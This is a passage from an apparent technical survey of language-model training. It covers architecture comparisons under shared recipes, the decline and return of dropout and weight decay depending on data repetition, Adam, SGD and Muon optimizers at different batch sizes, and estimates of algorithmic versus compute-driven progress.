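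A shared recipe can also favour one architecture. Researchers develop recipes by trying them on the architecture they already use, so an unfamiliar one starts at a disadvantage. The 300-pass recipe that Wightman and colleagues tuned for ResNet-50 raised the accuracy of a 152-layer ResNet from 78.3% to 81.8%, but lowered that of a mid-sized vision transformer from 81.8% to 79.8%. They argue that a fair comparison would use the best possible recipe for each architecture, but that finding it is impractical. Melis and colleagues came close to such a comparison by tuning each design with the same automatic tuner, but this took thousands of training runs on a very small dataset, and they still couldn't rule out that their setup favoured the LSTM.

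Narang and colleagues reply that a useful change should work without much retuning. They also tried 25 new configurations of one failed variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Only two did better than the first attempt, and the best had a loss of 2.265, still worse than the standard transformer's 2.182 after the same number of steps.

Their argument works well for a developer deciding what to add to an existing model. It is much weaker on whether an alternative could have replaced the transformer, because the field would then have spent years developing training recipes for that alternative. A failed design might have needed a different optimizer or a combination of changes that nobody has tried.

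Zhao and colleagues' results on residual paths illustrate the difficulty of separating architecture from training recipe. Attention Residuals scored 6 points below the baseline, and hyper-connections scored 2 points below it and then failed to train at the larger size. Moonshot and DeepSeek reported gains from similar methods in much larger models. Scale may explain the conflict, but so may the experimental setup, because the shared codebase allowed only a simplified version of hyper-connections and Zhao and colleagues did not tune any method individually.

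When an architecture is trained with a recipe developed for its rival, a loss is therefore only weak evidence against it, while a win is strong evidence for it. This makes the ConvNeXt result more impressive, since Liu and colleagues trained their convolutional network with a recipe that other researchers had developed for vision transformers.

### How often developers isolate a component's effect

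Developers of large models seldom publish the experiments that would separate these effects. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. Of these, 28 made a total of 73 claims of novelty in architecture or training. Only 19 of the claims (26%) came with a controlled comparison, in which the model size, data and number of tokens stayed the same. Another 20 came with a comparison that changed other things too, and 34 came with no comparison.

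Eleven of the 28 reports tested at least one claim with a controlled comparison, and four tested all their claims this way. OLMoE, for instance, reports a controlled comparison for each of its four claims. The share of controlled claims fell to 3 of 27 in 2025, but nine of the 27 came from a single report, and Türkoğlu sees no clear trend. None of the 26 reports from 2024 onward mentions more than one training run or gives the variation between runs, so readers can't tell whether a small gain is due to chance.

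Two language models coded the reports and a third settled their disagreements. A script checked that the models' quotations were genuine, but no human had checked the coding, so the exact counts are provisional. The counts also cover only what developers published. A company may run many controlled tests before choosing a design and leave them out of its report.

Apart from an optional feature that is off by default, the reference attention code for Qwen3 differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, which apply query-key normalization. Any large difference in performance between two such models is more likely to come from their size, data and training than from those four lines.

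## Dropout and other techniques that large-scale pretraining abandoned

Researchers have largely dropped several techniques they once treated as essential from pretraining, the main stage of a large language model's training. In the 2010s, they typically trained a network on the same data dozens of times and used regularizers to keep it from memorising the data. These included dropout, label smoothing, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) and early stopping (ending training when the loss on held-out data starts to rise). Large language models have mostly been trained on each piece of text only once or a few times, and under those conditions these methods help little or make the model worse.

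### How dropout works

At each training step, dropout sets each unit's output to zero with probability p. The usual version divides the remaining outputs by 1 − p to keep the average signal the same. After training, the network uses all its units.

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced dropout, leaving out a random half of the units on each training example. A unit can't depend on particular other units being present, so it has to learn a feature useful in many contexts. Dropout is also a form of model averaging that takes little compute. Each step trains a different "thinned" network, and the full network approximates the average of their predictions.

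In a linear model the effect is easy to calculate. If the prediction is Σwᵢxᵢ, the average squared error under dropout is

(y − Σwᵢxᵢ)² + [p/(1 − p)] Σwᵢ²xᵢ²

*Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) explains that dropout in linear regression penalises large weights, which makes it equivalent to weight decay with a separate strength for each input. If two inputs carry the same information, splitting the weight evenly between them halves the penalty, which discourages the model from relying on either one alone.

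### Why fresh data removes the need

Suppose one model trains on 1 million tokens for 50 passes and another trains once on 50 million tokens. They use the same compute, but their gradients mean different things. For a piece of text x that the model has never seen,

E[∇ℓ(x; θ)] = ∇L(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on x, θ is the model's parameters and L is the true loss, averaged over all text of that kind. Each batch of new text therefore gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient of L.

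From the second pass on, the equation no longer holds, because x has already influenced θ. The gradient now lowers the loss on those particular million tokens, which the model can do by memorising them. By the fiftieth pass, the model may have overfitted badly.

*Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024) splits the loss on new data into the training loss and a generalization gap. Regularizers usually raise the training loss in order to shrink the gap, so they do more harm than good when there is almost no gap to shrink. Dropout, for instance, randomly removes units during training. Its gradient is an unbiased estimate for the average loss over these thinned networks, not for the loss of the full network that people will use, and part of the model's capacity goes into coping with missing units.

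Label smoothing has a similar drawback. It trains the model to spread a small share of its probability, often 10%, evenly over all possible answers. Even a perfect model would give only about 90% to a token it could predict with certainty, which adds about 0.1 to the loss on that token. More data doesn't remove this error. Early stopping is unnecessary in a single pass if the held-out loss keeps falling until the compute runs out.

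Models also now have far fewer parameters relative to their training data. The LSTMs that Melis and colleagues tuned on Penn Treebank had about 27 parameters per training token, while the Chinchilla rule is one parameter per 20 tokens.

Regularization could still help on fresh data if it reduced gradient noise, since even unbiased gradients are noisy.

### Tests of dropout in a single pass

Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, trained a 45-million-parameter transformer for either one pass over 450 million tokens or ten passes over 45 million, with and without dropout. The single-pass model without dropout needed 20,000 steps to match the best loss that the ten-pass models reached in 65,000. Adding dropout to the single pass slowed learning. With ten passes, the best dropout rate was 0.1 for a model with 128 million parameters and zero for one with 18 million, which had less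 capacity to memorise.

Training at the time normally took many passes over the data. Komatsuzaki lists 100 for the first GPT model, 40 for BERT (a 2018 model that learns to fill in masked words) and either 20 or 100 for GPT-2. Dropout rates had already fallen from 0.5 in 2012 to at most 0.3 in the original transformer and 0.1 in BERT and GPT-2. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2023) lists GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM and LLaMA as models trained without dropout.

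Developers had mostly stopped using dropout before anyone tested that decision thoroughly. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) did so in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, using BERT and two Pythia models, which predict the next token and have 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They compared no dropout with rates of 0.1 for BERT and up to 0.3 for Pythia. They also tried "early dropout", which earlier work had recommended for reducing underfitting and which turns dropout off after the first 35% of training.

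The models without dropout had the lowest loss. They also did better on a test covering 67 grammatical phenomena and on answering questions about a passage, and marginally better on judging whether one sentence implies another. Early dropout was also worse than no dropout. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less damage than a rate of 0.3, averaged over three runs.

The larger Pythia model was unlikely to overfit in any case. Its stated batch size and number of steps imply at most about 12 billion tokens, or nine per parameter. The experiment still supports the single-pass argument, as does the fact that Liu, Bauer and Manning turned dropout back on when they fine-tuned BERT for two or three passes on small sets of labelled examples.

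Layer dropping, a relative of dropout that skips whole layers at random, had a similar history. Its inventors reported that it made BERT training more efficient, but they had trained for 186 passes over the data. *No Train No Gain* (2023) found that layer dropping helped by preventing overfitting over many passes, and gave no benefit when training used a single pass.

### From generalization to scaling

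Xiao argues that these cases reflect a change in the aim of training. When datasets were small, a network could fit its training data almost perfectly, and researchers worked to narrow the generalization gap. Large language models don't come close to fitting all their data, so researchers turned to lowering the training loss itself, mainly through scale.

L2 regularization, which adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, illustrates the change. On ImageNet, it lowered a ResNet-50's training accuracy from about 85.6% to 80.7% but raised its test accuracy from 70.3% to 76.4%. Xiao then trained four language models with 151 million parameters:

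| | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Without L2 | 2.980 | 2.952 |
| With L2 | 2.975 | 2.983 |

L2 regularization made almost no difference on its own, but weight decay lowered the loss by 0.028. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which is equivalent to L2 under plain gradient descent but not under the Adam optimizer. There was no visible generalization gap for weight decay to close, so it must have helped in some other way. A method can therefore remain useful after the problem that justified it is gone, and removing every "regularizer" from a recipe would be a mistake.

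Xiao also questions the older advice to use learning rates close to the highest stable value. The best rates for the language models were far below that value. The experiments were small, and each of the four losses comes from a single model, but the L2 result matches what large developers do.

### What repeated text is worth

The single-pass approach depends on a supply of new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, far more slowly than compute budgets.

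Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure the value of repeated text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion. They estimate the effective amount of data as

D′ = U[1 + 15(1 − e^(−R/15))]

where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. By this formula, 4 passes are worth about 3.7 times the original data, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times and 50 passes are worth 15.4 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

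The formula underestimates the loss under heavy repetition because it can't describe a loss that rises. Muennighoff and colleagues left out early stopping to see how far models would overfit, and the loss rose in their 44-pass runs. They expected that suitable regularization could prevent this.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. On the second pass, each token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Larger models memorise more easily, so spending extra compute on a larger model makes overfitting worse.

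Dropout becomes useful again when a model trains on the same data many times. Xue and colleagues trained T5, a model that reconstructs missing stretches of text, on 134 million tokens for 256 passes. It predicted missing tokens with 61.7% accuracy, compared with 64.6% after the same amount of training on fresh text. Of the regularizers they tried, including label smoothing and weight decay, only dropout helped much. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.3 in the feed-forward layers clearly improved a next-token model trained for many passes, while 0.5 was too high.

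### Stronger weight decay and ensembles

Weight decay may have done poorly for Xue and colleagues because of the strengths they tried. With 200 million training tokens and no limit on compute, Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes over the data together for each model size. The best weight decay ranged from 0.8 for a 150-million-parameter model to 3.2 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, compared with the usual 0.1.

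At the larger model's peak learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 3.2 removes 0.32% of every parameter at each step. Without new gradients, a parameter would shrink to about a third of its size in roughly 310 steps, less than half a pass. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, this would take 10,000 steps, longer than the whole eight-pass run. Strong weight decay therefore makes the model keep relearning what it stores, which probably favours patterns that recur across the text over details that appear once per pass.

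Kim and colleagues also trained ensembles, averaging the outputs of independently trained models. Dropout began partly as a way to approximate this averaging with less computation.

| Method | Estimated best loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, tuned size and passes | 3.75 | 1 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Unlimited ensembles of unlimited models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

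Data efficiency is how many times as much text the usual method would need to reach the same loss. The last two rows are extrapolations. Among the models that were trained, the best single model had a data efficiency of 2.09, and an ensemble of five had 3.75.

Members of a large ensemble worked best with about twice as many passes over the data and half as much weight decay as the best single model. Each member overfitted more, but averaging cancelled some of their separate errors. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so Kim and colleagues also trained one 300-million-parameter model on the original data and text generated by an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

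These methods use more compute so that they need less data. If each of the five 1.4-billion-parameter models made 16 passes over the 200 million tokens, the ensemble took about 1.3×10^20 FLOP to train. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same tokens would go with a 10-million-parameter model, which needs about 1.2×10^16 FLOP, or roughly a ten-thousandth as much.

### The point where regularization starts to pay

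*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) measured where strong weight decay goes from harmful to helpful, using hundreds of models trained with weight decay of 0.1 or 1.0. In a single pass over the data, the stronger setting gave a higher loss at every compute budget.

For repeated data, they added an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla formula. Its simplest form is

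P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters, and R and U are again the extra passes and unique tokens. Strong weight decay reduced the coefficient P by about 70%. A more detailed version of the formula predicted that strong weight decay would pull ahead at about 3×10^18 FLOP with 250 million unique tokens, and at about 10^19 with 500 million. They then trained models of the size, and for the number of passes, that it recommended for each setting:

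| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Perplexity, weight decay 0.1 | Perplexity, weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3×10^18 | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5×10^18 | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 10^19 | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 10^19 | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3×10^19 | 18.16 | 16.63 |

With 250 million tokens, doubling the compute from 5×10^18 FLOP brought no improvement under the usual weight decay, but perplexity kept falling under strong weight decay. Strong regularization is therefore nearly a precondition for gaining from more compute when data is scarce, although the same setting wastes compute when data is plentiful.

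### One regularizer in place of another

No particular regularizer seems to be indispensable, though. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 1 billion tokens. Cutting the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the best number of passes from 8 to 20. Small batches give noisier gradients, which probably make memorising harder. At the smaller batch size, the weight decay that was best for one pass remained best as the number of passes increased, so the noise seems to have provided much of the regularization that Kim and colleagues got from strong weight decay.

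Min then cut the documents into new training sequences on every pass, used one table for the input and output word vectors, and applied weight decay to that table. The loss fell to 2.946 and the best number of passes rose to 32. In two smaller models, these changes raised the best batch size from 64 to 128, as one would expect if they partly replaced the noise.

Training with small batches is slow because it requires many consecutive steps. Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion unique tokens could take more than 20 years to reach its best loss this way.

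Data augmentation has also returned in forms suited to text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next token from partly masked text as well as from the original. Added to strong weight decay, this had about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much unique data. According to Chai and Xiong, splitting repeated words into different tokens helps only under heavy repetition. Kim and colleagues note that some of the strongest open models trained on rephrased versions of existing text.

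Weak regularization can also distort comparisons between types of models. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, had appeared to learn more from limited data than next-token models. Xu and colleagues reproduced this result with 100 million tokens and the usual weight decay, getting losses of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for next-token prediction. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, respectively. Most of the apparent advantage came from comparing diffusion with a poorly regularized baseline.

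Strong weight decay may not help the largest models, since the experiments with it used at most 6 billion unique tokens and large models train on trillions. It also didn't help when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text, though repeated passes and ensembles did help.

Dropout can prove essential, useless or harmful when tested by removal, depending on the amount of data, the size of the model and the other regularizers used. Large networks trained on the small datasets of the 2010s needed something to limit memorisation, and dropout was one of several methods that could do it. It became unnecessary in language-model pretraining mainly because the supply of text grew much larger, not because of a better algorithm or more compute. If compute keeps growing faster than that supply, developers will need some form of regularization again.

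## Adam, plain gradient descent and newer optimizers

Adam, the optimizer behind most transformer language models, looks essential mainly when batches are large, much as dropout looked essential while training data was scarce. With small batches, plain gradient descent can train a language model about as well for the same number of operations, although training a large model this way would take many years.

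### How the optimizers differ

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the current batch's gradient gₜ by a learning rate η and subtracts the result from the parameters θ:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ

A common variant adds momentum, which means it uses a running average of recent gradients in place of gₜ. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

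vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηmₜ/(√vₜ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √vₜ scales each parameter's step by the usual size of its gradient. If one parameter's gradient stays at 1 and another's at 0.001, SGD moves the first 1,000 times as far, while Adam moves both by about η. AdamW, the usual version for language models, adds weight decay.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. Any matrix is a sum of independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Muon takes the momentum matrix and makes all these strengths roughly equal, so that a few strong directions don't dominate what the layer learns. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, follow Jordan's original design, which scales the matrix so that no singular value x exceeds 1 and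 then applies this polynomial five times:

f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Singular values of 0.7 and 0.01 become about 1.12 and 0.70, so a 70-fold difference shrinks to a 1.6-fold one. The calculation needs only matrix multiplications, which chips do quickly. Muon stores one extra number per parameter, Adam stores two, and SGD without momentum stores none.

### Why transformers seemed to need Adam

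*Is your batch size the problem* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) recounts that until about 2018, researchers used Adam only occasionally, because SGD with momentum usually produced networks that did better on new data. But by 2020, researchers were reporting that SGD could not train transformer language models at all.

Kunstner and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over SGD persisted, and even grew, when they removed the noise in the gradients by using the whole dataset for every step. This counts against an earlier explanation, that gradients from text are unusually noisy and Adam copes better with extreme values. The same group later proposed that the advantage comes from rare words, on which SGD lowers the loss much more slowly. Another explanation is that the loss has much sharper curvature in some parts of a transformer than in others, so no single learning rate suits them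 all.

Even on these accounts, a transformer may not need Adam in every layer. Rosie Zhao and colleagues closed most of the gap by adapting the learning rates only in the normalization layers and the final layer.

### Plain gradient descent with small batches

Srećković and colleagues looked for conditions in which SGD works. They trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on 1.3 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate and momentum for both SGD and Adam. With batches of 64 sequences, SGD with momentum performed about as well as Adam, but it fell further behind as the batch size rose to 256 and then 1,024. When they trained SGD for more steps at a large batch size, it kept catching up, so it could still learn but needed more steps. In longer runs with batches of 8 and 16 sequences, SGD finished ahead of Adam in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

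In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) dropped momentum too and cut the batch to a single sequence. They tuned SGD, Adam, Muon and the memory-saving optimizer Adafactor on a 30-million-parameter model. All four reached similar losses with the smallest batches, and the gaps widened as batches grew. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, SGD with one sequence per batch matched AdamW with 512, but that AdamW run used GPT-3's published settings without further tuning. When they tuned every learning rate on a 124-million-parameter model, SGD did slightly worse than AdamW.

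The runs in which SGD beat Adam probably understate what Adam can do. Srećković and colleagues kept β₂ at 0.95 for every batch size, which halves the weight of an old gradient after about 13.5 steps. That is about 14 million tokens with million-token batches, but only about 220,000 in their largest small-batch run, so Adam had much less data there for estimating each parameter's usual gradient.

Marek and colleagues fixed this by keeping the half-life constant in tokens, which means raising β₂ from 0.95 to 0.9999 when the batch shrinks from 512 sequences to one. With this change, Adam at batch size one beat both SGD and the AdamW baseline in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They also repeated an experiment by Xiao in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256, and the difference disappeared.

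SGD is therefore competitive at small batch sizes, but probably not better. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.67-fold gain for AdamW over small-batch SGD, and this gain did not appear to grow with scale.

### Why large batches favour Adam

For a fixed number of tokens, a batch 16 times larger gives a less noisy gradient but a sixteenth as many steps, so each step has to be longer to make the same progress. Marek and colleagues suggest that a better optimizer helps when steps are long, because the gradient describes the loss accurately only near the current parameters.

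A simple example is a loss with two parameters, one with a curvature of 1,000 and the other with a curvature of 1. Each SGD step multiplies a parameter's distance from its best value by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the curvature. Any learning rate above 0.002 makes the first parameter diverge. At 0.001, the second parameter's error shrinks by only 0.1% per step. After 16,000 steps that error is almost gone, but after 1,000 steps 37% of it remains. Reducing gradient noise doesn't help, because the steep direction still limits the learning rate.

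Adam can take shorter steps for the steep parameter and longer ones for the flat parameter. This matters less with small batches, because noise already forces every optimizer to take short steps. Momentum also matters less, because short steps don't overshoot, which leaves little back-and-forth movement to average out.

### The cost of small batches

A small batch leaves much of a parallel chip idle, though it doesn't need more operations per token. Marek and colleagues estimate that a chip needs at least several hundred tokens per batch to spend more time computing than moving data. A large cluster can therefore need a batch of many millions of tokens.

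Llama 3 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens in batches of about 16 million, which took roughly a million steps. With the 16,384-token batches that Srećković and colleagues used for their largest model, the same data would take about 950 million steps. At their model's speed of about two steps per second, training would last 15 years. Llama 3 405B is 400 times larger than their model, so each step would probably take longer.

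Adam therefore saves few operations compared with well-tuned SGD with small batches, but it makes training far faster because it lets developers spread each step over thousands of chips. Training at this scale nearly requires an optimizer that works with large batches, though Adam is only one of several that do.

### Newer optimizers after fair tuning

By 2025, researchers had proposed many replacements for AdamW, often claiming that they made training twice as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten of them against AdamW in models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that lowered the loss, until no change did. They then fitted formulas to predict good settings for the largest models.

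Many of the claimed speed-ups came from poorly tuned baselines. Several earlier papers had used a learning rate from GPT-3's recipe, and tuning it alone made AdamW up to twice as fast at training a 100-million-parameter model. Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair, since the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing optimizers partway through training can also mislead, because their loss curves may cross as the learning rate falls.

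Wen and colleagues measured speed-up like a compute-equivalent gain, but in training tokens instead of operations. No optimizer's speed-up exceeded about 1.4. The fastest, including Muon and SOAP, all used matrix operations. SOAP rotates each gradient so that its rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. Lion and Adam-mini store less than AdamW and were at most 5% slower, so Adam has close substitutes even with large batches.

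The speedup of the matrix-based optimizers over AdamW shrank from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon averaged 66.98% on ten downstream tests and AdamW averaged 67.15%. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, with the number of tokens set by the Chinchilla rule.

Batch size also affected these rankings. A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, published at about the same time, placed Muon below some improved versions of Adam. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to that benchmark's smaller batches, which held 20,000 to 100,000 tokens in its most carefully tuned runs, compared with at least 400,000 in their own.

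### Whether Muon's advantage must shrink

Moonshot's *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* had reported a much larger gain. It also found that Muon's advantage shrank in larger models, and traced this to parameter values that kept growing during training. With weight decay, Muon matched AdamW using about 52% of the compute.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, argue that the conflict comes mostly from how researchers choose settings for models too large to tune. They derived rules for adjusting each optimizer's learning rate with model size, and reduced weight decay in proportion to width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect rules, the speed-up quickly vanished as models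 grew.

Even small errors in the settings could account for the disagreement, because at the scaling exponent of 0.05 that Qiu and colleagues cite, the losses for gains of 1.1 and 1.4 differ by only about 1.2%.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the benchmark's lead author, proposes another remedy, called Hyperball. When normalization cancels the scale of a parameter matrix, an update has an effect only by turning the matrix. The angle of the turn depends on the update's size relative to the matrix's, which weight decay controls only indirectly. Hyperball holds both sizes constant.

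| Comparison | Parameters | Muon's speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.4–1.5 billion | 1.9 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 0.1 billion | 1.4 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 1.2 billion | 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.19–1.4 billion | 1.4 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026, with Hyperball | 1.2 billion | 1.2–1.3 |

Hyperball helps Adam too, so results that combine it with Muon don't isolate Muon's contribution. In a public speed contest, it cut the steps Adam needed from 5,625 to 4,875. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with Muon and Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports a gain of 1.55 for ordinary Muon and 2.01 for a version that handles the size and direction of the parameters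 separately.

The gain therefore shrank in the 2025 benchmark at least partly because of the benchmark's settings. These later tests don't establish that the gain holds at the largest scales, because most of the controlled comparisons stop near 1 billion parameters.

A difference in scaling exponent can also come from poor tuning. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports that Muon's loss falls faster with data than SGD's in a 100-million-parameter model. But its batches held about a million tokens, and its highest learning rate was 0.008. Srećković and colleagues used rates of 0.25 to 1 for SGD with momentum, so the SGD runs may have been far from optimally tuned.

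### Muon in large training runs

Several developers have nevertheless trained very large models with Muon. According to PyTorch, Moonshot's Kimi K2 used a variant called MuonClip, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in its loss. PyTorch also reports that Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using Muon for most of the model, for faster convergence and better stability, and AdamW for the word vectors, the output layer and the normalization parameters.

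These runs show that Muon works at scale, but without matching AdamW runs they don't show how much compute it saves. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, provide the closest comparison. They trained a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with 8 billion parameters active per token, on 1 trillion tokens. Muon had a lower training loss than AdamW despite using batches twice as large, but its test results were mixed:

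| Test | AdamW, 25-million-token batches | Muon, 50-million-token batches |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Coding average | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics average | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Commonsense average | 82.7 | 83.3 |

The Muon run also started with small batches and gradually enlarged them, while the AdamW baseline did not, so some of Muon's advantage may come from that schedule. Khona and colleagues set Muon's learning rate by matching the average size of its updates to AdamW's. Qiu and colleagues consider that rule incorrect, so better settings might help Muon further.

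In other experiments, Muon and SOAP remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW deteriorated. SOAP had to be modified first because its standard version calculated the rotation from out-of-date gradients. This caused temporary oscillations in a 621-million-parameter model and made an 8-billion-parameter model diverge.

Muon's own calculations also shrink relative to the rest of training as batches grow. For a square matrix of width d, five passes of the polynomial take about 30d³ operations, while training that matrix on B tokens takes about 6d²B, so the ratio is 5d/B. With Llama 3 405B's width of 16,384 and its 16-million-token batches, the ratio is 0.5%, the theoretical figure that *Dion* (2025) discusses. With a width of 2,048 and a batch of 16,384 tokens, it would be more than 60%.

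Muon's overhead in practice depends on the software. NVIDIA found that switching from AdamW to Muon lowered the rate of model computation by about 2% for Kimi K2 and about 4% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In the small models of *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026), the optimizer took more than half the training time. Muon won every comparison when both optimizers used the same amount of data, but AdamW won on language when both had the same training time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also reports that Muon had a lower loss at the same number of steps for every model size from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, but its slower steps cancelled some or all of that advantage.

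Muon's exact formula doesn't seem to be necessary either. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) built an optimizer that replaces the singular values with random numbers instead of making them equal, as Muon does. It matched Muon in models about the size of GPT-2. Removing the largest singular values improved on SGD but didn't match Muon, so the weaker directions also need strengthening.

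If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, a 1.4-fold gain equals just under three months of growth, and a 1.1-fold gain equals less than one month. Muon may save more time by allowing larger batches, as Adam did compared with SGD. Training on a trillion tokens takes 20,000 consecutive steps with batches of 50 million tokens, and 40,000 with batches of 25 million. Larger batches save time only if there are enough chips to process them in parallel, so a developer with a single graphics card would gain little.

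## How much of overall progress came from algorithms, data and compute

In controlled tests, most single inventions, such as SwiGLU or Muon, have a compute-equivalent gain of less than 2. Yet the best-known estimate of overall algorithmic progress puts the total gain between 2014 and 2023 at 22,000, or more than fourteen doublings. Part of the difference comes from the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. Part may come from better training data, which the estimate can't separate from better algorithms. The estimate is also very uncertain. For the most capable models, growth in compute seems to have contributed more than algorithms and data combined.

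### Inferring efficiency from published models

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues derived the 22,000-fold figure in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered perplexities on Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia articles for more than 400 language models, 231 of which came with enough information to use. If a newer model predicts these texts as well as an older one with fewer parameters or less training data, something other than scale must have improved.

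To measure that improvement, they started with the Chinchilla formula and let parameters and data become more effective every year:

L = E + A/(Ne^(aY))^α + B/(De^(bY))^β

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the annual rates of improvement. If b is 0.7, a model needs half as many training tokens as it would have a year earlier. Compute is about 6ND, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years.

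One study tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Over nine years, halving every 7.5 months gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, but halving every 22 months gives only 30-fold, and halving every 2 months gives 2×10^16-fold. The dataset contains no directly observed gain of 10,000-fold or more.

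Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, which makes up nearly 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. By that measure, 60–95% of the improvement in prediction came from larger models and datasets, and 5–40% came from algorithms. Algorithms accounted for 24% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3.

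Nearly all of the algorithmic gain in these comparisons came from using data more effectively, though better data would produce the same result. However, in a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho notes that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters.

### The transformer's multiplier

To estimate the transformer's contribution, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues multiplied the reducible loss of every transformer by a constant and fitted that constant to the data. The 103 transformers performed 5.4% better than the other 127 models would have with the same parameters and data. Matching that improvement by scale alone would take 9.6 times as much compute (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), equivalent to about two years of progress across the whole field at the estimated pace. The often-quoted factor of about 7 comes from the paper's first version, where the estimate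 was 7.2.

Gundlach and colleagues cite the same paper for a 60-fold gain. They probably took this from an example quoted in the paper, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's 2020 finding that a transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 network to translate English into French equally well. That figure covers a single task and includes three years of other improvements.

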